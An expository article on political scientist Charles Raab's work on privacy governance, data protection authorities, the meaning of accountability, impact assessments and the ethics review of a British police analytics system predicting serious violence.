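# Charles Raab on accountability and oversight of algorithmic and AI systems

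## Privacy regulators and their tools, 2003 to 2018

Charles Raab is a political scientist who studies how societies regulate the use of personal information, and he has extended that work to algorithms and artificial intelligence. He joined the University of Edinburgh's academic staff in 1964 and twice held its Chair of Government, according to the university's *Professor Emeritus Charles Raab*. He is a director of the Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance and Privacy (CRISP), which several British universities run together, and was a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

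Most of what Raab later wrote about AI grew out of data protection, the law and practice governing what organisations may do with information about people. Personal data are any information about someone who can be identified, such as a medical record or the location of a phone. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the data controller, and the person the data describe is the data subject. For example, a supermarket that runs a loyalty card scheme is the controller of its customers' data, and the customers are the data subjects.

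Privacy laws around the world share a core of principles that go back to OECD guidelines of 1980 and a Council of Europe convention of 1981. Roughly, a data controller should collect only the data it needs for a definite purpose, keep them accurate and secure, and be open about what it does with them. People should be able to see their data, correct mistakes and get a remedy when a controller breaks the rules. The legitimacy of the processing depends largely on their knowledge and consent.

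A data protection authority (DPA) is an independent public body that supervises data protection. The German state of Hesse set up the first one around 1970. DPAs in the European Union now work under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and replaced a 1995 directive. The regulation gives them some twenty-six powers and twenty-two tasks, including monitoring new information technology.

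### Instruments and regimes

With Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, Raab set out to map the means that governments and companies were using to protect personal information. Bennett and Raab, in *The Governance of Privacy*, which came out in 2003 and in an updated edition in 2006, sorted these policy instruments into four types:

- Transnational instruments are agreements above the level of the state, such as the OECD guidelines, the Council of Europe convention and EU law.
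- Regulatory instruments are national privacy laws and the authorities that enforce them.
- Self-regulatory instruments are those that organisations take up themselves. An organisation should, on the authors' view, make a public commitment, write it into a code, get a standards body to certify it and then earn a privacy seal.
- Technical instruments include rules built into the design of a system, state projects such as public-key infrastructure (an official system for issuing and checking encryption keys), and tools that individuals pick up for themselves, such as email encryption or cookie filters.

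In *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"*, Bennett and Raab (2018) explain that they preferred the term "privacy regimes" to the usual metaphor of a toolbox, which suggests separate implements and someone who picks the right one for the job. In a regime, instruments sometimes reinforce one another and sometimes conflict. Comparative studies had found, for example, that self-regulation produced disappointing results where no law backed it, so the value of the same code of practice may vary greatly between countries. A regime also includes the actors who depend on each other to make the instruments work: government policy-makers, the regulator, data controllers, data subjects, technology developers, advocacy groups and the media.

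Raab took up the actors again with the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops. *Privacy Actors, Performances and the Future of Privacy Protection* (Raab and Koops 2009) listed twelve kinds of actor, from constitution-makers to technology developers, and judged how well each did its part. The judgments, which they called "indicative best-guesses", were gloomy. Legislatures tended to trade privacy away for security, courts saw few privacy cases and seldom punished anyone, and most citizens had little idea of the threats they faced. Raab and Koops found DPAs diligent but short of staff, money and sometimes powers, and were inclined to blame these shortages on the legislation that set the DPAs up. Thinking in regimes is useful here because it helps explain a regulator's weakness by looking at whoever wrote its mandate and its budget.

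### The seven roles of a regulator

Bennett and Raab broke the work of a DPA down into seven roles. Most authorities play several at once.

- Ombudsman: the DPA looks into complaints and recommends a remedy. Bennett, in *Stronger enforcement powers for Canada’s Privacy Commissioner?*, describes the Canadian commissioner as essentially this, an official who investigates and recommends but cannot issue binding orders.
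- Auditor: France's DPA, the CNIL, can inspect a controller on its own initiative, as SGI's *Effective Data Protection*, a comparative survey of governments, notes.
- Consultant: Estonia's inspectorate answers queries about the use of data, according to SGI's *Data Protection Authority*.
- Educator: the same inspectorate works to make the public more aware of how organisations use data.
- Negotiator: a DPA works out the terms of a code of practice with the industry that will have to follow it.
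- Policy adviser: when the EU took up plans to simplify the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's DPAs sit together, prepared joint opinions on them. The EDPB (2026) insisted that simplifying must not turn into deregulating.
- Enforcer: in June 2026 Italy's DPA fined the telephone company Wind Tre 16.7 million euros for unlawful telemarketing and other infringements, as the EDPB (2026) reported.

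The mix of roles differs between countries and changes over time. By 2018, Bennett and Raab saw DPAs doing more education and enforcement, and growing pressure on countries such as Canada and Australia to give their commissioners more than an ombudsman's powers. The roles can also interfere with one another. Hielke Hijmans, a legal scholar who later wrote with Raab, warned that having so many duties could compromise DPAs' core duty of securing compliance, though he granted that these duties had made them strong.

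### What had changed by 2018

Facebook and Twitter did not exist when the first edition of the book appeared, and few people outside technical laboratories had heard of big data analytics. Fifteen years later, Raab and his co-author reassessed how well their four types still applied.

The book reported some 43 general national privacy laws by the mid-2000s, most of them in Europe. By the end of 2016, 120 jurisdictions had one by the criteria of the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, which require national scope, a minimum set of principles and some official means of enforcement. Bennett and Raab put little weight on the totals because the laws vary so much in their mechanisms and effect.

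They found no wholly new type of instrument during this growth, but existing ones were being combined in new ways. The GDPR took in several tools that had begun as voluntary measures or outside Europe, including codes of practice, seals, impact assessments (studies of the harm a system may do, made before anyone uses it) and data protection "by design" (building safeguards into a system from the start). They suggest that privacy governance may now be "co-regulatory" everywhere, with the regulator advising, the company collecting proof of its own diligence, and sanctions held in reserve.

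The finding of stability calls for some caution. The authors deliberately kept their old typology to allow comparison over time, and a category as broad as "technical instruments" can include almost any invention. They also concede that the book left out international courts, which they had come to regard as central. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice established the so-called right to be forgotten in a case against Google, and in 2015 it struck down Safe Harbour, a framework for sending personal data from Europe to the United States. Such rulings can be classed as "transnational", but that explains little about how they work.

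Bennett and Raab thought the larger change was in the reasons people gave for having the instruments at all. The older "privacy paradigm" rested on the individual's rights and consent, but four other ideas had gained ground beside it. The first was accountability, which Raab understands as the duty to give others an account of one's conduct that they can question and act on. The second was ethics, which had returned with new advisory groups in Brussels and in British policing and data science, although Bennett and Raab could not tell whether this was more than fashion. The third was risk and harm, which appeared throughout the GDPR. Bennett and Raab also reported that a RAND Europe review of the earlier EU directive had never mentioned rights. The fourth was the social value of privacy. Scholars including Raab argued that free association and democratic politics depend on privacy, so its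 loss hurts even people who care little about their own.

Some of these ideas conflict. A regulator who thinks in terms of risk can accept a small intrusion on many people in exchange for a large benefit, which a regulator who thinks in terms of rights will find much harder to accept. The authors worried that some of the new thinking might discard long-standing principles. Enthusiasts for big data were already attacking the principle of consent, arguing that nobody can ask permission for uses not yet imagined.

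### Do regulators understand the technology?

A privacy law needs a regulator who can tell what a system does with people's data, and Raab suspected that many regulators could not. He and Ivan Szekely, a former chief counsellor to Hungary's data protection ombudsman, surveyed 79 authorities on this for *Data Protection Authorities and Information Technology* (Raab and Szekely, 2017). The survey covered 32 national authorities, 46 regional ones such as those of the German states and the Swiss cantons, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They emailed a short questionnaire in September 2015 and promised anonymity. They asked the authorities to assess their own knowledge instead of testing it, because they expected test results to be contestable.

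Forty-four authorities had answered by January 2016, when the two researchers presented the results to a panel and an audience of specialists at a conference in Brussels. Three more answered afterwards, and Szekely's later conference slides (2018) give the final response as 47 of 79, or 59.5 per cent, including 27 of the 32 national authorities.

Most respondents rated the technical expertise of data protection authorities in general between 5 and 7 out of 10. They tended to rate their own office higher, which two panellists attributed to people's habit of thinking themselves better than others. Among legal, policy and investigative staff, the share who knew information technology well was unrelated to the authority's size. No authority where that share was 10 per cent or less thought it was enough, and even some with more than half wanted more. The dissatisfied authorities most often blamed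 their budgets, followed by difficulty finding qualified people. Some said that public salaries could not match private ones, or that they preferred to hire lawyers.

Most authorities wanted to build expertise in-house, because they needed it all the time and because employing an expert would cost less. Only five preferred to rely on outsiders. Almost all said they liked to get involved early in decisions about technology, but the discussion in Brussels showed that many do not manage to. When asked which technologies would matter most, 43 authorities named a surprising 68 different ones, each mentioned about twice on average. This may show how fast the field was moving, or it may equally show that regulators had no shared idea of what to watch.

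A survey like this cannot show how much the DPAs knew. They assessed themselves, IT professionals filled in only two of the questionnaires, and more than half of the regional authorities never answered. But self-assessments are probably too favourable, which makes the shortfall in knowledge the DPAs admitted easier to believe.

Brave (2020), a report from a web browser company, blamed governments for not giving data protection authorities enough technical staff or money for court cases. The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever* cited the report's findings that only six national authorities had more than ten specialist technology investigators, seven EU states had one or two, and half of all the regulators received less than 5 million euros. Britain's regulator, the largest in Europe, had about 3 per cent of its 680 staff, or roughly twenty people,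 working on technical privacy issues, according to ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse*. Brave markets its product on privacy and has an interest in tougher enforcement, though staff counts are harder to distort than self-ratings.

In *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that underfunding and lack of staff were still keeping data protection authorities (DPAs) from carrying out their full mandates. It also found that new laws such as the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, would add to their work. The study is based on 70 interviews with DPA representatives in all 27 member states, held between June 2022 and June 2023 (Riehle 2024, *GDPR in Practice*).

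Since then the authorities have tried to share their resources. The EDPB runs a Support Pool of Experts to strengthen DPAs' capacity to supervise and enforce. In 2025 the pool published work from seven projects, some of it on AI and large language models, and started nine more, according to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) discussed letting the DPA that receives a complaint lend resources to the DPA that leads the case. The lead is usually the DPA of the country where a company has its main European base, so Ireland's authority has led on Google and Facebook. In 2016 one of the Brussels panellists had suggested a similar idea, a centre through which DPAs would exchange technical experts for limited periods.

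So the shortfall has very likely persisted. Its current size is harder to judge, because interviews and pooling schemes do not show how many engineers a typical DPA employs or what they can do.

### Inferences about groups

More engineers would not solve the whole problem, because part of it lies in what the law protects. Bennett and Raab observed that organisations increasingly make decisions about people based on inferences about the groups they presume those people belong to. In *Privacy, Security, Surveillance and Regulation*, a lecture to informatics students, Raab (2017) added that profiling may create such groups as well as identify them.

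Suppose a lender finds that 8 in 100 people with a certain browsing pattern miss their payments, compared with 3 in 100 of everyone else, and refuses all applicants who show the pattern. Of every 100 people it refuses, 92 would have paid. An applicant who would have paid gains nothing from her right to correct her data, because everything the lender holds about her is accurate. Withholding consent would not help her much either, because the pattern came from other people's data and would remain if the lender deleted hers. She may not know that the group exists, let alone that she is in it. If she does complain, the data protection authority receives a complaint about one person, but the unfairness can be seen only by comparing how the lender treats the whole group with how it treats other applicants.

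The GDPR does a little to protect collective interests by making it possible for a non-profit body to bring a complaint on a person's behalf, even without her mandate. Otherwise it treats the data subject as an individual and, as Bennett and Raab put it, "not a member of a group or a category" with collective interests to defend. They hoped that impact assessments might be extended to cover such interests, but doubted how far lawmakers and regulators could move beyond their focus on individuals.

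Raab and Szekely were writing about big data analytics. Their reasoning readily applies to a machine-learning model that scores borrowers or suspects, though they did not make that claim in 2018. In either case, a regulator looking for the pattern has to examine the system and its results across many people. That requires the kind of staff that data protection authorities told Raab and Szekely they could not afford or could not find.

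## Accountability as giving an account to the public, 2012 to 2017

In his 2012 chapter *The Meaning of ‘Accountability’ in the Information Privacy Context*, Raab asked what accountability would have to involve for organisations to explain their use of people's data in a way that the people affected could dispute. A regulator with enough engineers could find out for itself what a system does with the data, but Raab also wanted an explanation from the organisation that runs the system. The chapter is about personal data and does not discuss AI, though its reasoning applies to a loan decision whether a clerk or a model makes it.

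"Accountability" had been a popular word among regulators, businesses and consultants since about 2009. *The Accountability Approach to Privacy and Data Protection* (Bennett, 2012), the next chapter of the same book, called the idea fashionable and pointed out that it had always been a central principle of privacy law. Raab suspected that most people who used the word meant something weaker than it implies.

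### Responsibility and accountability

The OECD guidelines make the data controller accountable for complying with the measures that put the guidelines' other principles into effect. An explanatory note adds that the controller remains accountable even if it hires another firm to do the processing. Raab read "accountable" here as more or less "responsible and liable". The principle does not name anyone to whom the controller must answer.

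He found the same slippage in a Canadian policy of 2002, which required government institutions to carry out privacy impact assessments. Its "Accountability" section listed what senior officials had to do, but not what they had to say about it, to whom or when, although summaries of the assessments had to be available to the public. Raab compared the section to a job description, which might help in deciding whom to reward or punish but was insufficient.

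European regulators came closer. The Article 29 Working Party, the forum of EU data protection authorities that the EDPB later replaced, published an opinion on accountability in 2010. It noted that most European languages have no easy translation for the word and listed alternatives such as "reinforced responsibility" and a French phrase for rendering accounts. It then settled for discussing measures to ensure compliance. Raab thought the Working Party had started with the right distinction and then abandoned it. A company can adopt every such measure without explaining itself to anyone outside.

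Raab turned to Richard Mulgan, a scholar of public administration, to recover the distinction. Mulgan separates internal accountability, which concerns an official's conscience, professional standards and superiors, from external accountability, in which an outside person or body investigates and can impose sanctions. Raab thought external accountability suited privacy better, because data subjects, regulators and the general public are all outside the organisation that holds the data. He also took from Bennett the point that any such arrangement has to specify what the organisation is accountable for and to whom.

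The other main source was a 1985 book on British government by Andrew Gray and William Jenkins, who tie accountability to stewardship. One party, the principal, entrusts something to another, the steward, who must then present an account of what became of it. Gray and Jenkins use the term "codes" for the shared and often unwritten understandings between the two about what the steward must do, how the steward must report and how the principal will judge the report. Accounting standards are a written example.

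Raab cast data controllers as stewards of the personal data they process. The comparison is imperfect, because people often never entrusted their data to the company that ends up with it. Raab thought this perhaps strengthened the company's duty. But in Gray and Jenkins's scheme the duty comes from the act of entrusting, so it needs another basis when nobody entrusted anything. The chapter suggests one by describing the audience as people whom the organisation acts on and whom its actions affect. That seems the better basis, and it would also cover someone a lender turns down because of a pattern in other people's data.

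### Three levels

Raab had worked out part of the argument decades earlier. In 1978 he, Andrew McPherson and David Raffe gave a paper at an educational research conference in Leeds, which later contributed to a book on secondary education. They argued that explaining society and holding a government accountable both require reasoned scepticism and agreement about what counts as evidence. On this view, a minister's claim about schools should face the same kind of test as a sociologist's theory about them.

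The 2012 chapter starts from the root of the word. To give an account is to tell a story, and Raab distinguished three levels of obligation:

1. On the weak definition, an organisation must report back on its actions.
2. On a stronger definition, it must report back, and the audience can interrogate the account and produce other accounts of its own.
3. On the strongest definition, both of these hold, and the audience can also bring sanctions to bear where there is general agreement that the organisation has given a bad account of itself, either through its inaction or because the account it produced was unsatisfactory.

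In the earlier example, a lender refuses everyone with a certain browsing pattern, although 92 in 100 of them would have repaid their loans. At the first level, the lender publishes a statement that its model is accurate and reduces losses. At the second, a consumer group obtains the figures and publishes how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. At the third, a regulator can penalise the lender for how it treats applicants, or for a misleading statement about that treatment.

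Raab noted that the legal and political theorist Mark Bovens had made a similar analysis. In Bovens's version, which *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) summarises, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question both the information and the conduct. Bovens also expects the actor to report regularly, which Raab does not mention in his three levels.

The phrase "general agreement" in the third level is a weakness, because an accused organisation has strong reason to withhold its agreement, and its supporters may do the same. In practice a court or regulator decides, and the chapter does not explain how far their verdict has to reflect what the public thinks.

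### The annual report

Raab's main example is a company's annual report to its shareholders. The report describes what the company made and sold, how much profit it earned, whether it met its hiring policy and why it moved a factory. What the company did is separate from the story in the report. Shareholders see very little of what the company does, so they need the story to learn what happened and to understand what the managers were trying to achieve.

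Independent auditors check the financial part of the report against accounting standards. Raab pointed out that these standards are conventions shaped over time, and that a different story could be told about the same money. Auditors don't check the rest of the report in this way. It may be partly propaganda, including the glossy photographs of the board, and it may omit a damaging labour dispute, the unemployment that the factory left behind, or the resignation of several Asian women whom the company had passed over for promotion. A reader who learns of these things may think worse of the company both for what happened and for omitting it.

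Readers can learn of alternatives to the company's account only under conditions that often do not hold. They need the data behind the results, since an audience that sees only the bottom line cannot work out a different one. They also need the skill to analyse the data, and a free press and other media that can break the company's monopoly on information about itself. Transparency is therefore necessary for a challenge, but it does not provide analytical skill or free media.

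Raab's most demanding condition is that people must be able to question the categories an organisation uses in its reports. Anyone who wants to test a government's claim that unemployment is falling, for example, has to be able to question what it counts as unemployment. Similarly, if a lender treats a payment four days late as a default, its critics may want to count again with a limit of thirty days, which they cannot do from a summary. Raab concluded that the audience must somehow be involved in producing the account as well as receiving it. Critics, in turn, must bring evidence for their alternative and defend it under the same rules.

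### The Accountability Project

Raab used these conditions to judge the most developed scheme of the time, the Accountability Project. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), which belonged to the law firm Hunton & Williams, ran the project and wrote its papers. Ireland's data protection commissioner hosted the first phase, known as the Galway Project, in 2009, and its French counterpart, the CNIL, hosted the second in Paris in 2010. The Galway participants listed in *Accountability*, CIPL's compendium of the papers, included people from Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the data company Acxiom, officials from seven countries' privacy regulators, and one person from the campaign group Privacy International. Taking part did not imply endorsement.

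The Galway paper set out five essential elements of an accountable organisation:

1. The organisation commits itself to accountability and adopts internal policies consistent with external criteria, such as the law.
2. It has mechanisms to put those policies into effect, including tools and training.
3. It has systems for internal oversight and external verification.
4. It is transparent and gives individuals ways to take part.
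5. It has means of remedying harm and is subject to external enforcement.

The Paris paper turned these into nine activities: written policies, executive oversight, staffing, staff education, continuing risk assessment, periodic review of the whole programme, handling complaints and breaches, internal discipline, and redress for people whose privacy the organisation has put at risk.

The project began from the failure of consent. Much American law relied on companies to publish a privacy policy and on customers to read it and choose, which in effect left each customer to police the market. As data analysis and business relationships grew more complex, people could not do this well even with the policies in front of them. CIPL therefore wanted to move the main burden to organisations, which would have to use data responsibly whether or not anyone had consented. Each organisation would choose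 measures to suit its data and risks. A company with sensitive records and many contractors might need to do more than one without them, and both could spend less on routine regulatory notifications that protected nobody. Existing law would still apply, and regulators or independent "accountability agents" would check the results.

This approach deserves to be taken seriously because it requires more of companies than a consent form does, and it could protect people who never read a policy or never had a choice. CIPL also acknowledged that it had left questions unsettled, including when reviews should take place and how the public could know that the agents deserved trust.

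Raab objected that the project had described responsible behaviour in detail but had given almost no description of the account itself. He counted the word "demonstrate" 19 times in the 17 substantive pages of the Galway paper and 30 times in the 10 substantive pages of the Paris one, but neither paper explained what a demonstration would contain. The company in his example publishes its report in an established form at a fixed time of year, while the data controller only had to be ready to demonstrate its good practice when the proper authorities asked. Raab found the nearest thing to an account in the passage on risk assessment, where an organisation is expected to show its criteria, how it decided to reduce the risks and whether its steps worked.

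The papers support Raab's main point, although a word count proves little by itself, since an author can repeat a term and still define it. They name individuals among those to whom an organisation is accountable, and they provide for privacy notices, access to personal data and a complaints procedure, but they do not give individuals the evidence that the organisation shows to its examiners. In terms of Raab's levels, the project provided for reporting and sanctions but mostly left out the stage between them, at which the public questions the organisation's account and gives another.

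Raab was less than fair on one detail, his objection that an organisation might even certify itself. The Paris paper does propose self-certification, but a regulator or recognised agent would then review the filing, hear complaints and carry out spot checks.

CIPL developed its case further in *Accountability Q&A* (2019), which denied that accountability was self-regulation or served only industry. It argued that where a law requires accountability, the lack of a verifiable privacy programme would be a violation even if nothing else had gone wrong. It also recommended accountability as a cure for "consent fatigue". It listed individuals, along with regulators and business partners, among those who could ask for a demonstration, but what they would receive was still vague. By then the GDPR had made controllers legally responsible for demonstrating compliance, yet *On the Principle of Accountability*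 (2020) still had to ask what a demonstration looks like and whether it should differ with the audience.

### Who checks the checkers?

Data protection is a specialised field, so Raab accepted that regulators and third-party agents would have to act on the public's behalf. But they are also stewards, because the public has entrusted them with the checking, so they owe it an account of how they checked. If an agent let a company skip some of the nine activities, for example, Raab wanted the company's reasons and evidence, and the agent's decision, to be open to challenge. He suggested that civil society organisations could play an important part because they are independent in principle, but said they would have to be accountable too.

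This chain could go on indefinitely, and Raab did not say where it would stop. In Gray and Jenkins's scheme it should end with the principal, the public, but the public needed proxies because it could not judge the original account.

The regress is probably less serious in practice, because each account covers less ground than the one before. The company must explain how it handles millions of records, but the agent must explain only why it approved the company. A journalist or a parliamentary committee may be able to follow the agent's explanation without mastering the company's. Different bodies can also check one another, as when a campaign group exposes a lax regulator. The chapter does not make these replies, although both depend on the openness it demands at every stage.

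The Galway paper recommended that commercial agents set prices that would cover their costs and build up working capital while remaining affordable to the organisations that used them. An agent that depends on fees from the companies it judges has a reason to be lenient. Public regulators have less reason to be, but many of those that Raab and Szekely later surveyed lacked the technical staff to question a difficult account.

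### Will anyone read the accounts?

Raab conceded that an audience might fail to test an account because it was "just too boring". The difficulty grows with the amount of information. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents that must answer for how they performed a task, considers having the agent hand over its entire record. That works only if the recipient has the capability, resources and attention to analyse the record, which the paper describes as highly unlikely for a human. It suggests that the agent could instead choose a summary, which the two sides then refine through questions. This saves the reader's time but brings back the problem of the annual report, because the party being examined decides first what to leave out.

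Raab has a partial answer, because his second level requires that the audience be able to challenge an account, and one capable journalist or rival researcher can do that for thousands of people who never read it. But this works best for organisations that attract attention. If a small lender refuses someone a loan, she may find that nobody has ever examined its figures, and she is unlikely to have the time or training to do it herself.

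### The missing procedures

The chapter has a gap similar to the one it found in the Accountability Project. Raab listed questions about the rules and procedures for testing an account but wrote that there was "no time to develop these parts of the argument". In *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things*, a study of internet-connected household devices, Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018) restated the three levels. They found them useful as an "abstract navigational aid" but objected that they do not specify what a good account consists of. A manufacturer could not learn from the chapter how often to report, what to include or who would settle a dispute.

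Raab could reply that he was offering a standard for judging procedures, and he did use it to good effect on the Accountability Project. He also suggested as a model the methods scientists use to test theories and resolve disagreements. Those methods are a good model for attitudes such as openness and a willingness to look for other explanations, but they help less with disputes between a company and its critics. A regulator has to decide a complaint and can't leave it open for decades, as scientists can with a question. And when critics challenge a data controller, the controller usually holds nearly all the evidence, so the critics need a legal right to see it before they can argue about it.

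### Honest accounts of bad conduct

Raab (2017) returned to the subject in *Information Privacy*, an essay he wrote in September 2016 and posted the following year. He critically examined the ethical approaches that organisations were developing to satisfy data protection law, including the GDPR, and argued that they needed to take important dimensions of accountability more seriously.

Alexandru's *Lecture 21*, an Edinburgh computing lecture whose slides were developed from a presentation by Raab, cites both the chapter and the essay and applies ethics to the chapter's distinction between conduct and story. Alexandru asks whether a controller's processing of data is ethical, and separately whether its story about the processing is honest, free of spin and willing to admit error. In the lecture's view, a story cannot make dubious conduct ethical. For example, a company might confess that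 it failed to protect people's privacy and explain exactly how, but this would be ethical only in procedure, not in substance, unless the company then did better.

The 2012 chapter warned that an account may contain propaganda. The lecture examines more closely why people believe such accounts. They may lack information or any means of evaluating the account, but they may also want the product, or live in a culture that readily forgives ethical failures. Customers' acceptance of a company's explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is sound.

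Partly for that reason, the lecture makes the controller accountable to society as well as to the data subject. The justification is that society has a stake in truthfulness as well as in privacy. Everyone, including people whose data the controller does not hold, should be able to inspect the controller's account, reject it and put forward another. This audience is much wider than the regulators and business partners of the Accountability Project, which makes it more likely that someone competent will examine the account.

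It does not give the controller a reason to be honest. The lecture lists some reasons, such as reputation and a smaller risk of exposure. It then raises the question of what happens if the controller benefits from dishonesty, either because nobody cares what the controller does or because social, legal and ethical institutions are too weak to stop the dishonesty.

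## Impact assessment and police data analytics, 2012 to 2020

An impact assessment requires an organisation to explain its plans before it uses a system that might harm people, while it can still change the design or drop the idea. Raab spent much of the 2010s trying to widen what such assessments cover, mostly with David Wright, managing partner of the consultancy Trilateral Research. He also helped advise on the ethics of a plan by British police forces to use data analytics against crime.

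### How a privacy impact assessment works

An assessor starts from a list of principles and turns them into questions about the planned system. Suppose a city wants to put cameras in its main square. One principle requires a definite purpose, so the assessor asks what the cameras are for. Based on other principles, the assessor asks how long the city will keep the footage and who could get hold of it. A poor answer points to a risk. The assessor judges how serious the risk is, and the city looks for a way to reduce it, such as deleting footage after a week. People the system might affect can also take part in the assessment. Raab and Wright (2012) pointed out in *Surveillance* that, in an extreme case, an organisation could abandon a project whose faults it cannot repair.

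A privacy impact assessment does little good if the managers who approve and fund the project never look at it. In 2013 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), paid Trilateral to study how assessments fit with the methods organisations already use to manage projects and risks. Raab worked as an independent consultant on the resulting report, *Privacy impact assessment and risk management* (Wright, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2013). The ICO's *Conducting privacy impact assessments code of practice* (2014) has a section mapping project and risk management onto the assessment process.

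### What the usual assessment misses

Wright and Raab (2014) argued in *Privacy principles, risks and harms* that most privacy impact assessments are data protection impact assessments. The two follow almost the same process, but a data protection impact assessment covers only personal data. The distinction mattered because the EU was then considering the law that became the GDPR, which might make the narrower kind compulsory.

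Wright and Raab used seven types of privacy, building on a list by the Australian privacy specialist Roger Clarke. These cover a person's body, behaviour, communications, data and images, location, thoughts and feelings, and association with others. They then took eleven principles from an international standard, ISO 29100, and marked which types each one protects. They matched none of the principles with behaviour, thoughts and feelings, or association. This is a large gap, even though they called the matches indicative and someone else might fill in the table a little differently.

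In the example of the square, the city might replace its cameras with sensors that follow anonymous figures and record no faces. There may then be no personal data for a data protection assessment to examine. But some people may still stay away from a demonstration if they know that the police can watch a crowd form.

Wright and Raab added nine principles, worded as rights, that would apply even where nobody processes personal data:

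- dignity, meaning freedom from attacks on one's person or reputation
- being let alone, at home for example
- anonymity, including when expressing a view
- autonomy, or thinking and acting without surveillance
- individuality and a unique identity
- meeting and associating with others without surveillance
- confidential communications
- travelling, physically or online, without surveillance
- not having to pay to exercise one's privacy rights, or getting worse service for exercising them

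They also proposed pairing each principle with examples of the harm that follows from breaking it. For this they drew on the political scientist Perri 6, who sorted privacy risks into injustice, loss of personal control and loss of dignity. Injustice includes "unjust inference", which describes the treatment of the borrowers whom a lender refuses because of other people's browsing habits. This category would at least give an assessor a reason to ask about those borrowers.

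Wright and Raab wanted assessments to count harm to groups and to society, but nearly all of the nine principles they added are rights held by individuals, and they describe their examples as risks to individuals. Only the right to associate is plainly about people acting together. Under these principles, residents of a neighbourhood that gets more than its share of police attention would each have to make their own case.

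A data protection principle tells a data controller what to do, but Wright and Raab also acknowledged that it is often unclear who has to respect a right to travel unobserved, because surveillance comes from so many places. They warned that such principles could remain "mere celebratory rhetoric" with no link to policy. But they argued that existing rules on consent, purpose and transparency could restrain people who carry out surveillance, whether or not personal data are involved.

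The ISO list also repeated a problem that Raab had complained about two years earlier. It defines accountability as giving a named person in the organisation the job of carrying out its privacy policies, which makes that person responsible for a task but does not oblige anyone to explain themselves to the public. The 2014 article adopted the list anyway, and its example of harm under this heading is an organisation that has assigned accountability to nobody.

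*Developing and testing a surveillance impact assessment methodology* (Wright, Friedewald and Gellert, 2015), from work funded by the European Commission, describes a broader assessment that covers ethical, social, economic and political issues as well as privacy. Wright, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), including Raab, wrote questions for each group with a stake in a surveillance system about whether the system is necessary, whether it is proportionate, and whether anyone is consulting the people it affects. They also proposed measures to keep surveillance within what its operators can justify and to reduce its effects on individuals, groups and society. For the city, assessing necessity means asking whether better lighting would make the square just as safe without cameras.

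### Ethics and algorithms

This work was about privacy and surveillance, and applying it to AI is an extension. Raab wrote about AI directly in *Information Privacy, Impact Assessment, and the Place of Ethics* (2020). He called the debate on the ethics of AI and other data-hungry technologies "flourishing but confusing", and described a rush to define principles and frameworks. He reviewed examples of these and then turned to forms of impact assessment that put ethical and social values first. An ethical impact assessment is used to judge whether a project is right as well as lawful, and an algorithmic one to examine how a system's outputs may affect people. The article ends by discussing governance and how to make judgments based on ethics.

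In a review, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, similarly called for a single assessment of police algorithms that would cover data protection, human rights and the risk of discrimination, as The Next Web's *UK police are using AI to predict who could become violent criminals* reported.

A longer list of values does not help an assessor choose between them. The police project that Raab later advised on faced such a choice about ethnicity data. Its developers left ethnicity out of a model that predicted violence, presumably to avoid singling out minorities. But its reviewers thought ethnicity might help another model find victims of modern slavery. The principle of fairness could support either decision, so someone has to judge each case.

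### Advice on a national police system

West Midlands Police, the second largest force in England, led a consortium of law enforcement bodies that wanted to use advanced analytics across the country. Their project, the National Analytics Solution, was meant to prevent harm, reduce crime and protect vulnerable people. The force commissioned an ethical review from the Alan Turing Institute's Data Ethics Group and the Independent Digital Ethics Panel for Policing. The reviewers were Raab, Jonathan Cave, Jennifer Davis and Burkhard Schafer from the first group, and Neil Brown, Bryan Edwards and Jennifer Housego from the second.

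The institute's record of the review, Raab, Cave and colleagues' *Ethics Advisory Report for West Midlands Police* (2017), is dated 28 July 2017, but according to its summary the two groups delivered the report in 2018. The police welcomed the report as an impartial contribution and published a reply. According to the institute, they were "actively drawing on" the advice as they worked out how to govern the project. The institute was describing its own influence as an adviser, and it did not identify anything in the design that the police changed.

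The project went ahead as the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), with money from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Nine bodies founded it, including London's Metropolitan Police and the National Crime Agency. Between September 2018 and April 2019 it tried out uses of data on serious violence, modern slavery and police staff wellbeing.

### The serious violence model

In 2019 the West Midlands force and its Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees it, set up a standing ethics committee. The committee gives the commissioner and the chief constable independent advice on the work of the force's data laboratory, under the *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019). It also took on projects from outside the laboratory, including NDAS. Housego, who helped write the earlier advice, became a member. The minutes of the November 2019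 meeting do not list Raab.

At that meeting the committee examined the model for "most serious violence", which meant violent crime with a gun or a knife. The model used crime reports and intelligence records from the West Midlands and West Yorkshire forces to score how likely a person was to commit a first such offence within two years. The police wanted a list of perhaps 100 to 150 people per force, because a force could not work with many more. Superintendent Nick Dale, who presented the model, said the police would offer only support and would not use the scores to investigate anyone.

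Dale put the model's precision, the share of people on the list who would go on to offend, at 54 per cent. About 1,300 of the 2.4 million people in the data, or roughly 0.05 per cent, had committed a first offence of this kind. He therefore considered a list that was right more than half the time an unprecedented chance to intervene early.

The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2019) recorded that almost all of its members thought 54 per cent very low. Of every 100 people the model picked out, 46 would come to police attention as likely attackers when they were not, and the members warned that help based on such a mistake could do real harm. They asked whether officers already knew about the people the model picked out, and what would happen to someone who refused help. They had seen no legal advice or data protection impact assessment for this model, and said they could not advise the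 police to go ahead without them. They voted unanimously to ask for more information.

The missing assessment is striking because it was a basic study of the model's risks to personal data, the narrow kind that Wright and Raab had thought insufficient. The developers were already showing a mock-up of the screen that officers would use, but the reviewers still had no such study and were working out many of the questions themselves in a meeting.

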